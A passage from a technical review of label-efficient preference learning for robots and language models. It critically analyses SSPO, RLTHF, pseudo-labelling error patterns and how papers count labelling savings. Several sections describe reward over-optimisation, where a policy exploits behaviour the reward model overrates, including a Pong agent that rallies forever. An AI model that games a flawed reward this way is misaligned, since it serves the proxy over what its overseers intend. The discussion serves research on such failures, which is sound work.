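|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | About 3 in 10 million | 99.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 16% | None |

When the distributions overlap, some threshold still minimises the errors, but the theorem no longer applies. In the second example, about 3,300 of the 20,786 single answers would get the wrong label, more than five times the number of labelled pairs.

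The assumed share of good answers, $p$, also matters. If 90% of the single answers in the second example were good, a threshold of 1 would still mislabel 16% of them, while calling every answer good would mislabel only 10%. Setting $p$ to 0.9 would move the best threshold to about −0.1 and reduce the errors to 7%. The right value of $p$ is unknown without labels for the single answers, so Lee and colleagues use 0.5.

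The theorem also covers only the labelled pairs, whose winners are known. Extending it to single answers assumes that their scores follow the same two distributions, which is doubtful because an answer's probability also depends on its prompt. Suppose a good and a bad answer score −4 and −6 on one prompt, and −9 and −11 on another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of −7.5 labels both answers to the first prompt good and both answers to the second bad. A fixed threshold doesn't remove the prompt's effect on the scores, which cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

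### Where did the improvement come from?

For their main experiments, Lee and colleagues trained three language models (Phi-2, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct) on 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback, a dataset of labelled pairs. The single answers came from UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers. These are the win rates for Mistral in percent, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers:

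| Method | 611 labelled pairs | 6,113 labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| SPA (generates and labels new answers) | 18.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO plus imitation of all single answers | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| DPO plus imitation of all single answers | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 |

SSPO trained with 611 labelled pairs beat every ordinary baseline that had ten times as many. It also scored slightly higher than SPA, which reached 26.2% when trained on all 61,135 pairs.

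Most of the improvement came from training on 20,786 additional answers, though pseudo-labels may have helped a little. The evidence is in two imitation rows that appear only in an appendix. These runs trained the model to imitate all the single answers that SSPO used, without pseudo-labels. With 611 pairs, imitation raised DPO's score by 9.5 points, and SSPO scored only 0.2 points higher than that. SimPO is the closer comparison because SSPO uses its loss. SSPO beat SimPO with imitation by 1.6 points with 611 pairs and by 2.7 with 6,113. For comparison, a win rate of about 27% on 805 questions has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points if each question counts as a win or a loss.

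The ordinary baselines also had very little training. DPO and SimPO made only one pass through 611 pairs, which takes about ten updates with batches of 64. SSPO made two passes through more than 21,000 items, or about 670 updates, at a learning rate 20 times as high. The paper lists no score for Mistral before preference training, so it isn't clear whether ten updates changed the model at all.

One of Lee and colleagues' examples also points to imitation. Asked how to sew on a button, a model trained with another method, KTO, answered in two sentences. The SSPO model wrote a numbered guide much like an UltraChat answer on the same subject, and a model can learn this format by imitation, without any pseudo-labels.

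A poor choice of $p$ can lower the score by more than the pseudo-labels raise it. With 6,113 pairs, changing $p$ from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7 lowered Mistral's score from 30.0% to about 29%, slightly below DPO with imitation. At 0.1 and 0.9, the score fell below 26%.

SSPO's advantage was also less consistent than the paper claims. For Llama3 with 1% of the labels, SSPO scored 14.8%, while SSRM, which pseudo-labels pairs above a confidence threshold much as SURF does, scored 14.9%. KTO with 10% of the labels scored 16.7%. In a medical test with a Mistral-based model and 1% of the labels, DPO did best. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gives marks out of ten for answers to 80 questions, Mistral scored 7.7 with SSPO and 7.7 or 7.8 with SPA.

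Because the UltraChat answers have no preference labels, these experiments can't show how many pseudo-labels were right. The nearest evidence comes from a toy task in which the shorter of two words is the right choice. With 10 labelled pairs and 1,000 single answers, SSPO picked the right word 84% of the time and SimPO 76%. With 1,000 pairs, both reached 98%. But SSPO also scored 76% when half of the ten labels were reversed, which should leave no information about the right choice. Chance or an existing tendency of the starting model, GPT-2, may explain part of SSPO's success with correct labels.

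### A language model as the judge

The main SSPO experiments apparently involved no human judgement. UltraFeedback's labels are AI feedback, as the title of the paper introducing it states, and GPT models judged the answers. The results show that SSPO can reduce the number of labels needed from one AI system while producing answers that another rates well. Whether people would prefer those answers is untested, and so is the accuracy of SSPO's medical advice, since a judge model can reward a clear and confident answer that is wrong.

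Judges can also favour models that learned from related models. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of Mistral-7B on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had both judge the copies on AlpacaEval 2.0. On average, a judge's win rate for the copy trained on its own answers was 18% above the mean of the two judges' win rates for that copy. When the pair was GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the effect was only 1%. The bias grew with the share of generated answers in the training data.

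If a GPT model wrote many of the UltraChat answers, such a bias could raise the scores of both SSPO and the imitation runs. That would exaggerate their lead over the other baselines but have less effect on the small gap between SSPO and imitation.

### Sending people only the suspicious pairs

SSPO collects no new labels after training begins, but reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback does. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested the latter method in *RLTHF* on two sets of paired answers: HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 training pairs from conversations with an assistant, and TL;DR, which has 93,000 pairs of summaries.

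1. A general-purpose model, GPT-4o, labels every pair according to written criteria.
2. A reward model trains on these labels. The system then ranks the pairs by the labelled winner's score minus the labelled loser's.
3. The curve of these differences has two sharp bends. Labels above the upper bend (the "elbow") are mostly right, while many below the lower one (the "knee") are wrong.
4. The system reverses the sign of the difference at the elbow to get a "reflection point". If the elbow is at +3, this point is at −3. Pairs beyond it have their labels flipped automatically, and human labelling starts there.
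5. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on machine labels from the more reliable part of the ranking.

The process uses a random quarter of the data. People label 4% of that quarter in each round, so six rounds cover 6% of the full dataset, or about 9,700 pairs for HH-RLHF. The reward model from the last round then labels the full dataset. As in ROVED, a label is flipped when disagreement is strong, and a person labels the pair when disagreement is weaker.

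Xu and colleagues used 6% human labels for HH-RLHF and 7% for TL;DR. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on the first and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the second. They then trained a small language model with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its answers with those of the same model before DPO, giving these win rates in percent:

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
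|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o plus 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Full "human" annotation, after correction | 55.7 | 60.2 |
| Original human labels | 51.0 | 59.4 |

The same number of human labels helped much less when the pairs were chosen at random. In a separate test on HH-RLHF that began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy started at 75.0%. After five rounds, it was 75.7% without human labels and 87.7% with them. It reached only 75.8% when people labelled just as many pairs but the system neither repeated their labels nor dropped the less reliable machine labels.

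No annotators took part in these experiments, however. Xu and colleagues used the human labels already in the datasets, which they first "corrected" by training a reward model on all of them and reversing every label it contradicted (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR). The corrected labels therefore all match this reward model's preferences. In effect, the "human" in RLTHF is a scripted teacher whose preferences another reward model can easily learn.

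This makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. A reward model trained on the fully relabelled HH-RLHF data reached 91.8% accuracy. If a quarter of the test labels were also reversed, that model could agree with the original human labels on at most 83% of pairs.

Xu and colleagues corrected the labels because human mistakes would otherwise be concentrated in the difficult pairs that RLTHF selects. They argue that annotators with fewer pairs to judge would make fewer mistakes. That is plausible, but difficult pairs are probably harder for people too, and with corrected labels the experiment cannot show how much such mistakes matter. The finding that RLTHF beats full human annotation therefore still needs to be tested with real annotators.

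Other signals can be used to choose which pairs people label. *Targeting Misalignment* proposes asking for more feedback where the policy and the reward model conflict, on the view that neither has learned enough there. SSPO couldn't use this signal because its policy and reward model are the same network.

### Comparing with robotics

SSPO's threshold resembles Zhan and colleagues' classifier more than SURF's filter, because it rates one item at a time. Both SSPO and the classifier need these ratings to be comparable across very different items. A common threshold is harder to justify for a language model's answers than for a robot's behaviour, because each prompt is a new task, while a robot usually has only one.

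Continued human input helps robot systems cope with distribution shift, but RLTHF uses the same set of answers throughout. Its later rounds help because each improved reward model reveals other labels that may be wrong, and spreading the labels over several rounds gave up to 4.2% better accuracy than collecting them all at once. Neither RLTHF nor SSPO collects labels on the answers the language model writes as it improves, so distribution shift could still cause errors that more work on the old answers wouldn't reveal.

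Language models also begin with far more relevant knowledge. A robot's reward model usually starts with random weights, while GPT-4o's labels supported 75% to 79% accuracy before RLTHF added any human labels. SSPO started from models that had already learned to follow instructions and, according to Lee and colleagues, had trained on UltraChat, so it needed its 611 labelled pairs only to adjust existing behaviour. The same saving is unlikely for robot systems that learn a task from scratch.

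Checking the result is harder, though, because an open-ended answer has no true reward that a simulator could compute. Either a judge model or people must evaluate the answers. At 5 to 10 minutes per comparison, people would need 67 to 134 hours to judge one model on AlpacaEval's 805 questions, longer than the 51 to 102 hours needed to label SSPO's 611 training pairs.

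## How errors in predicted labels reach the reward and the policy

Two sets of preference labels with the same error rate can produce very different agents, depending on whether the errors are random or, as with ROVED's embedding model, recur on every similar pair.

### Mistakes at random

Suppose a person prefers A with probability $P$, and accidental slips reverse a share $e$ of all answers, whatever the clips show. A recorded "A is better" is then either a genuine answer for A or a reversed answer for B:

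$$P_{\text{obs}} = (1 - e)P + e(1 - P) = e + (1 - 2e)P$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $P_{\text{obs}} - 0.5 = (1 - 2e)(P - 0.5)$. When $e$ is below 0.5, the factor $1 - 2e$ is positive, so the segment the person prefers still wins most of its recorded comparisons. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the other segment wins most of the recorded comparisons.

The ranking stays the same, but finding it takes more labels. When a pair is nearly even, label errors barely change the variance of a single label, but they multiply the lead to be detected by $1 - 2e$. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so each label provides about $(1 - 2e)^2$ as much information as a clean one. The table also shows the effect on a pair with a true score gap of 2.

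| Share reversed | Recorded preference for A | Gap that a plain Bradley-Terry fit would give | Worth of a label on a near-even pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.42 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

With 20% of answers reversed, 1,000 labels on near-even pairs therefore carry about as much information as 360 clean ones. The loss is greater when one segment is strongly preferred. If the true preference is 95% and slips reverse 10% of answers, a label carries only about a quarter of the information of a clean one, because slips outnumber genuine votes for the other segment. Anyone who knows $e$ can at least undo the shrinking of the gaps. Christiano and colleagues did so in 2017 using the formula above with $e = 0.05$.

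These figures are a best case, because they assume that the reward model pools similar pairs. A large network can instead memorise individual wrong labels. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues found that reversing 10% of the answers often hurt both PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method.

Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, the technique that STAR uses, with targets of 0.95 and 0.05. The gains on Walker with 500 queries were marginal, probably because smoothing does little to weaken the effect of a wrong label. If the reward model is 99% sure of the right answer and the label is wrong, smoothing reduces the slope of the loss only from 0.99 to 0.94. The 2017 correction, which Lee and colleagues cite as their precedent, adjusts the prediction instead of the label and reduces the slope to 0.15.

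### An estimator that never saw a fall

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) replaces the constant $e$ with a function $N(A, B)$, the probability that the labeller gets the pair $(A, B)$ wrong. Where $N$ exceeds 0.5, most labels reverse the true order, and collecting more labels on similar pairs reinforces the error.

An overall error rate may not show whether the errors are concentrated on one kind of behaviour. For example, an estimator might mislabel 100 of 1,000 pairs that cover ten kinds of behaviour, with 100 pairs of each. If the errors are random, each kind has about 10 wrong labels. If all 100 errors fall on one kind, the reward model gets perfect labels for nine kinds and learns the opposite of the human preference for the tenth. Querying the estimator again on the same pairs doesn't help, because a fixed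 model gives the same labels every time.

Suppose a person scores clips of a walking robot by speed, giving one point per unit of speed and taking off 10 points for a fall. The early clips all show upright walking at various speeds. An estimator with one weight for speed and one for falling correctly learns from these clips that faster is better. But the falling weight is multiplied by zero in every labelled clip, so it has no effect on the loss, and training leaves it at its starting value, close to zero.

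Later the agent learns to sprint at speed 7 and fall over at the end. Someone has to compare this with a steady walk at speed 2.

| | Sprint with a fall | Steady walk | Preferred | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 7 − 10 = −3 | 2 | Walk | 99.3% |
| Estimator | 7 | 2 | Sprint | 99.3% |

The wrong label passes a confidence threshold of 0.99, and a test for disagreement between several estimators doesn't catch it. If three estimators happened to start with weights on falling of −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, they would all give the sprint a probability of more than 99% of being preferred.

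A wrong predicted label can lead a new reward model to reward falls, not just ignore them. Training on the label "sprint is better" raises the weights on both features that distinguish the sprint clip, its higher speed and its fall. A human label on the same pair would lower both weights. The old labels on upright clips would then push the speed weight back up, so the lasting change would be a lower weight on falling.

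### What could have warned the estimator?

Unlabelled clips can show that falls are a distinct kind of behaviour, and pooling similar clips can reduce the effect of occasional mistakes in the human labels, but neither shows whether the person minds a fall.

Information theory makes this limit exact. Write $\theta$ for what the person wants, $H$ for the human labels, $M$ for the machine labels and $U$ for the unlabelled behaviour. For an estimator that starts from scratch,

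$$I(\theta; M \mid U) \le I(\theta; H \mid U)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing the human labels can make their content easier for a reward model to use, but can't add to what they reveal about the person.

A pretrained vision-language model does not have this limit and may well have learned that people dislike falls. But its labels reflect what people in general tend to like, and this person may want falls, for example if they are training a stunt robot.

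### Experiments with repeated mistakes

Li and colleagues used a scripted teacher on three locomotion tasks and reversed some of its labels, either at random or according to a rule. One rule reversed the pairs on which the reward model was closest to 50/50. Another also took into account how similar the two segments were. The agents learned with RIME, whose filter targets random errors. These are average returns over five runs:

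| Task | Which labels were wrong | 10% wrong | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| | Reward model unsure | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| | Unsure and similar | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
| Quadruped | Random | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
| | Reward model unsure | 460 | 340 | 195 | 120 |
| | Unsure and similar | 326 | 231 | 156 | 91 |
| Walker | Random | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
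| | Reward model unsure | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |
| | Unsure and similar | 762 | 660 | 369 | 170 |

The full results cover eight rules at four error rates. Rule-based errors gave lower returns than random ones in 30 of 32 comparisons on Cheetah and 24 on Quadruped, but in only 11 on Walker. The standard deviation across runs was often above 100 points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

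Of the rules for adding label errors, the one most like a flawed estimator reversed labels where the wrong answer agreed best with the reward model's prediction. RIME's filter detects labels that contradict the reward model, so it should miss these errors. On Cheetah at a 40% error rate, the return was 26, compared with 309 for random errors. On Quadruped at 30%, it was 85, compared with 313. On Walker, these errors did less harm than random ones at every rate, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the filter's effectiveness depends on the task.

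Deferral will produce errors in the pattern of the "reward model unsure" rows if people find the doubtful pairs hard too.

Repeated mistakes can also do much less harm than random ones. Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, compare images of a cart balancing a pole. The smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, got 46% of its labels wrong. An agent trained on those labels scored −201, while an agent trained with the same share of random errors scored −2,237. Most of the wrong labels were on nearly identical images, so the reward model could still learn that an upright pole is better than a fallen one. The 32-billion version got only 7% of its labels wrong, and its agent scored −158, worse than the −22 of the agent trained with random errors, though Li and colleagues ran the larger versions only once. In a harder task, pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm,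 the three versions got 30% to 46% of the labels wrong and no agent succeeded.

An estimator's error rate is a poor predictor of how well the agent will perform, because confusing two equally good segments does almost no harm. It would be more useful to know how much better the rejected segment was in the pairs the estimator mislabelled.

### A guess that confirms itself

When a reward model trains on its own predicted labels, a slightly wrong prediction can become a confident one. Suppose the model scores segment A 0.2 higher than segment B, although the person would prefer B. That gap corresponds to a predicted probability $P$ of 55% that A is better. Each update on the rounded label "A is better" widens the gap by the step size times $1 - P$. With a step size of 0.1, $P$ rises to about 65% after 10 updates, 90% after 100 and 99% after 1,000, without any new answer from the person.

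A confidence threshold keeps the 55% guess out of training only until something raises the estimator's confidence above the threshold. In the example of the falling robot, what the estimator had correctly learned about speed was enough to raise it.

Li and colleagues found some evidence that self-labelling can amplify a teacher's errors. Using imperfect teachers, they compared SURF with PEBBLE, RIME and RUNE, another method without a filter. SURF often did worst of the four on Cheetah, and they suggest this amplification as the reason. That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because they didn't count SURF's wrong pseudo-labels or run it without pseudo-labels.

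### Behaviour moves away from the labels

An estimator's accuracy can also drop because the agent's behaviour changes the pairs it has to label, even if the estimator itself stays the same. Suppose it correctly labels 95% of pairs in which the agent stays upright but only 10% of pairs that include a fall. While the agent never falls, the estimator's accuracy is 95%. Once 40% of the pairs include a fall, its accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 10%, or 61%. A test on the original pairs would still give 95%.

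The reward model for the Pong agent that learned to rally forever had this problem. Its labels all came from the start of training. The same problem may explain why Cao and colleagues' agents did worse with 700 teacher labels and 700 predicted labels than with the teacher labels alone.

In *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) regard systematic online learning as essential because an existing set of preferences may be biased or cover the wrong behaviour, and the rater may not be very competent. Their method keeps a range of plausible reward and environment models and uses the uncertainty across them to decide what to explore next. It did better than existing methods in simulation and image generation.

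### Training finds what the reward model overrates

Training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it overrates by mistake. This makes distribution shift a bigger problem than it would be if the agent's behaviour drifted at random. If one answer in 1,000 is badly overrated, a person checking a handful will probably miss it. A system that generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of generating at least one such answer, and will then probably choose it.

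Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for language models. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, then optimised a policy against the proxies. As they optimised harder, the true score, given by the gold model, first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

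They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

which peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or the best of about 1,400 answers, and going further makes the answers worse. For reinforcement learning the formula was $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$.

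Random and systematic errors affect this curve differently. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and that the true score and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance. An answer that scores one point higher on the proxy is then half a point better on average, so this kind of noise reduces the benefit of optimisation but never makes further optimisation harmful. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. In their example, longer answers were always better among the labelled pairs, so the proxy keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps.

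Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons hardly did better than chance, whatever their size. Training four times on the same labels did not improve the gold score, but using four times as many labels helped substantially.

Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of collecting new labels as the policy changes, but did not test it. Splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score if the coefficients stayed constant. The benefit also depends on correct labels for the new behaviour, which an estimator wouldn't provide if its existing errors affected how it judged that behaviour.

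Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's win rates. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting the objective for length didn't prevent over-optimisation. SSPO, whose policy scores its own answers, could have the same problem.

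### How far can a given number of labels take a policy?

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that in a simplified model, the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. They tested the square-root-of-logarithm form with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

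If $p = 1$, for illustration, cutting the comparisons from 10,000 to 1,000 lowers the ceiling by only 12%, from 4.45σ to 3.90σ. But it also lowers the divergence at which the labels become the limiting factor, from 9.9 to 7.6. Anyone who makes this cut should therefore also optimise the policy less, or risk the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

The bound covers every way of using the $M$ comparisons, so machine labels computed from them can't raise it. But the model draws each answer's true reward independently, so labels on some answers reveal nothing about the rest. This assumption excludes the structure in unlabelled data that an estimator might benefit from. Aouad and colleagues found the same form with noisy labels, but the noise was random, following the Bradley-Terry formula, so the experiments don't show what happens when the same mistake recurs.

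### Correcting the bias with a random sample

A person can measure an estimator's bias by labelling a random sample of the pairs it has labelled. Suppose we want to know how often people prefer the faster of two clips. Let $m$ be the machine label and $h$ the human one, each 1 if the faster clip wins and 0 otherwise. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - m_j)$$

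The first term averages the machine labels on $N$ pairs that nobody checked. The second measures their error on $n$ random pairs that a person checked. The expected value is right however bad the estimator is, because its bias appears in both terms with opposite signs.

Suppose an estimator labels 10,000 unchecked pairs and picks the faster clip in 80% of them. In a random sample of 400 pairs, it picks the faster clip in 78%, while a person picks it in 67%. Subtracting this 11-point difference from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 69%. If the estimator and the person disagree on 15% of pairs, the standard error is 1.9 points, compared with 2.4 for the 400 human labels alone. Adding the machine labels therefore makes the 400 human labels as informative as about 610. If they disagreed on only 3% of pairs, with little overall bias, the 400 labels would be as informative as about 2,400. Because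 the human labels correct for the estimator's bias, a poor estimator does not bias the final estimate, but it saves little human labelling.

The same correction works for a reward model because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label. The corrected loss is the average loss on all the machine labels, plus the average loss on the human labels for the sample, minus the average loss on the machine labels for the same sample. In expectation, this equals the average loss with human labels on every pair.

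Rare mistakes are harder to correct. If 1% of the pairs contain a fall, a random sample of 400 pairs includes about four with a fall. If only 0.1% do, the sample has a 67% chance of including none. The average bias may then look small while the error that the policy will later exploit goes unnoticed.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how targeting suspicious pairs for human labelling can bring back the bias. Suppose a language model used as a judge overrates longer answers by 10 percentage points on coding questions and underrates them by 10 points in casual chat. On an even mixture the errors cancel, and the judge appears unbiased towards length. If the selection rule picks 80% coding questions, the judge overrates longer answers by an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, and the reward model learns to favour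 length.

Du and colleagues therefore model human and judge preferences together, with separate parameters for the difference between them. Their system chooses comparisons that reveal human preferences even after allowing for that difference. They tested 17 judges with 15 budgets on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots' answers. Their method lowered a proxy policy's average regret, the shortfall caused by an imperfect reward, by 29.1% compared with a similar design that ignores the need to estimate the judge's bias. However, the method needs earlier data from both people and judges to learn the form of that bias, and they show that errors in this step can reverse its advantage.

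### Deciding which labels to buy

A sample can also favour suspicious pairs without introducing bias, as long as we select pairs at random with known probabilities. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs look like falls. Selecting each of these with probability 0.4 and every other pair with probability 0.036 again gives about 400 human labels, but about 40 of them are now for suspected falls. Weighting each label by one over its pair's selection probability restores the original proportions. The weights are 2.5 for suspected falls and about 28 for the rest.

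*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works out the best probabilities for a more general problem. Its method, preference-calibrated active learning (PCAL), starts with items that each have two free labels predicted by AI models. For a price of 1, a person says which prediction is closer to the truth, so the "preference" is between two predicted labels rather than two pieces of behaviour. For a higher price $\rho$, the person supplies the true label, which also shows which prediction is closer.

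1. A first batch of fully labelled items shows how much the predictions and the comparisons reveal about the truth.
2. From this, PCAL estimates how the variance of the final answer depends on the probability of buying a true label, a comparison or nothing for each item.
3. It finds the probabilities that minimise this variance within the budget, and then draws at random for every item.
4. It weights the true labels by one over their probability, and uses the comparisons and the free predictions to reduce the remaining variance.

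In a simpler version where all items have the same probabilities, comparisons are worth buying if $\rho$, the ratio of a true label's cost to a comparison's, exceeds the ratio of the information they provide. For example, if a true label provides five times as much information as a comparison, comparisons are worth buying when a true label costs more than five times as much.

Dong and colleagues prove that, with enough data and up to a small tolerance, PCAL does at least as well as spending the whole budget on true labels for random items, even if the models that interpret the predictions are wrong. They also prove that the cheaper data can't entirely replace true labels. If the true labels contain any information that the comparisons miss, the variance grows without limit as the probability of buying true labels approaches zero.

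One test of PCAL estimated how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe", using 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness and predictions from GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model. With the price of a true label set at 100 times that of a comparison, PCAL gave narrower confidence intervals than methods that used only true labels, and its intervals contained the correct value about 90% of the time, as intended.

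However, Dong and colleagues computed the comparisons from the politeness ratings, so the comparisons contain no human errors of their own. The budget also excludes the 1,000 labelled requests that PCAL used to plan its purchases. Without the planning step, those labels could have been used directly in the estimate.

PCAL estimates a statistic of a fixed collection and doesn't train a reward model or a policy. An agent in training keeps producing new behaviour, so the probabilities and the correction would soon be out of date. A person would have to label a new random sample whenever the behaviour had changed much, and until then the estimator's bias on the newest behaviour would be unknown.

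## What the reported savings count, and where the cases agree

The claimed savings range from 30% to 99.8%, but these percentages measure different things. Some papers divide the number of labels by the agent's timesteps, some compare hours of human work, and others compare their query counts with an earlier method's.

### Shares of the agent's experience

Cao and colleagues write that their estimator needs human feedback on less than 0.01% of the agent's interactions. Their agents trained for 30 million timesteps. The run without an estimator used 1,400 human labels, or 0.0047% of timesteps. When the estimator supplied 30% of the labels, the human share dropped to 0.0033%. Both figures are below 0.01%, so meeting that threshold is not evidence that the estimator helps.

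Christiano and colleagues claim to need feedback on "less than 1%" of interactions, which looks a hundred times worse. The conference version's abstract gives about 0.1%, and the text claims a reduction of roughly three orders of magnitude, which is also 0.1%. The appendix gives enough detail to check these figures for Atari. Each clip has 25 timesteps and each comparison has two clips, so 5,500 comparisons show 275,000 timesteps of play, or 0.55% of the 50 million in a run. Dividing labels by timesteps, as Cao and colleagues do, gives 0.011%, so neither method produces the 0.1% figure.

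| Run | Labels | Timesteps | Labels per timestep | Share of timesteps shown in clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games, 2017 | 5,500 | 50 million | 0.011% | 0.55% |
| Enduro, keeping level with other cars, 2017 | 1,300 | 4 million | 0.033% | 1.6% |
| Cao and colleagues, no estimator | 1,400 | 30 million | 0.0047% | 0.14% to 0.56% |
| Cao and colleagues, 30% predicted | 980 | 30 million | 0.0033% | 0.10% to 0.39% |

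The ranges for Cao and colleagues assume clips of 15 to 60 timesteps, as in the 2017 robot tasks, because they report using the same settings. Most of the apparent hundredfold improvement therefore comes from counting labels instead of the timesteps people watched.

With $N$ labels, clips of $k$ timesteps and $T$ timesteps of training, the share shown to people is

$$\frac{2kN}{T}$$

Doubling the length of training halves this share, although the person makes just as many judgements. An estimator that slowed learning down, so that the agent had to train for longer, would therefore look more economical. The Enduro agent shows the reverse. It needed only 1,300 labels, but its training was so short that people saw 1.6% of its experience, more than the abstract's 1%. (If the 4 million are raw game frames, with four to a timestep, the share is 6.5%.)

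### Hours and queries

Zhan and colleagues get 84% by comparing 0.08 to 0.83 hours of labelling for their system with 0.5 to 5 hours for the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues. The 5 hours come from Atari, which Zhan and colleagues did not attempt. On the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons, which take 58 minutes at 5 seconds each. The saving relative to those 58 minutes is between 15% and 92%.

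The 5 seconds per query is an optimistic assumption, because each of Zhan and colleagues' clips lasts 5 seconds. Someone who watches both clips side by side and then takes 3 seconds to decide needs 8 seconds, which alone would reduce the 84% to about 73%.

Their other figure, 99.8%, has no stated baseline. For the Hopper robot, they estimate that the classifier saved 17.5 hours, or 12,600 comparisons at 5 seconds each. If people spent another 0.08 to 0.83 hours, the saving is between 95.5% and 99.5%, close to the claimed 99.8%. But training Hopper did not require 12,600 human comparisons. That number is 18 times the number used in 2017, and 24 times the 525 labels the classifier itself would supply over 200 episodes in the larger setting.

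Ghosh and colleagues count queries and report that ROVED needs 50% to 80% fewer than PEBBLE. This is a better measure because both methods learn the same task and the length of training doesn't affect the count. The reported saving still depends on the query budget given to PEBBLE. They tried budgets between 1,000 and 30,000 and looked for the smallest that gave a success rate above 50%, so unless those budgets were closely spaced, PEBBLE may have needed fewer queries than they gave it.

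A percentage saving also doesn't show how much labelling remains. ROVED's best result without transfer, an 80% saving on Drawer Open, probably still took 5,000 queries, or 6.7 hours at 750 queries an hour. Cao and colleagues' 30% saving leaves 980 labels, or 1.3 hours at the same rate.

### The same number of human labels, with and without the estimator

A more informative test fixes the number of human labels and compares the agents' final performance with and without the estimator. Write $J(N)$ for the performance of an agent trained on $N$ human labels alone, and $J^+(N)$ for one that gets machine labels as well. The estimator helps if $J^+(N)$ is higher. To express the benefit as a saving, find the number of human labels $N^*$ with which the plain method does equally well, so that $J(N^*) = J^+(N)$. The saving is then

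$$1 - \frac{N}{N^*}$$

SURF used 400 queries on Window Open and PEBBLE used 2,500, a saving of 84%. The saving would be 60% if PEBBLE had needed only 1,000. Cao and colleagues' estimator seems to have a negative saving at 700 labels, because the agents did worse with 700 predictions added than without them.

Everything else has to be equal too, including the rule for choosing pairs, the unlabelled data and the amount of training. With 611 labelled pairs, for example, SSPO scored twice as high as plain SimPO, but training SimPO to imitate the same unlabelled answers cut the gap from 13.5 points to 1.6.

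In the cleanest test for robots, SURF added pseudo-labels to PEBBLE on three tasks and changed nothing else. LEASE ran this comparison on 12 datasets and found average gains of 1 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. Cao and colleagues ran it with 700 labels but not with 980, the number their claim is based on. Zhan and colleagues did not run it.

ROVED is harder to classify. It beat SURF and MRN with the same number of trusted labels, but neither has its pretrained embedding model. The comparison lacks a control that doesn't train on that model's labels. Such a control is awkward to build because ROVED also uses those labels to decide which pairs to send for trusted labelling. It would have to compute the labels, use them to choose the pairs, and then discard them before training.

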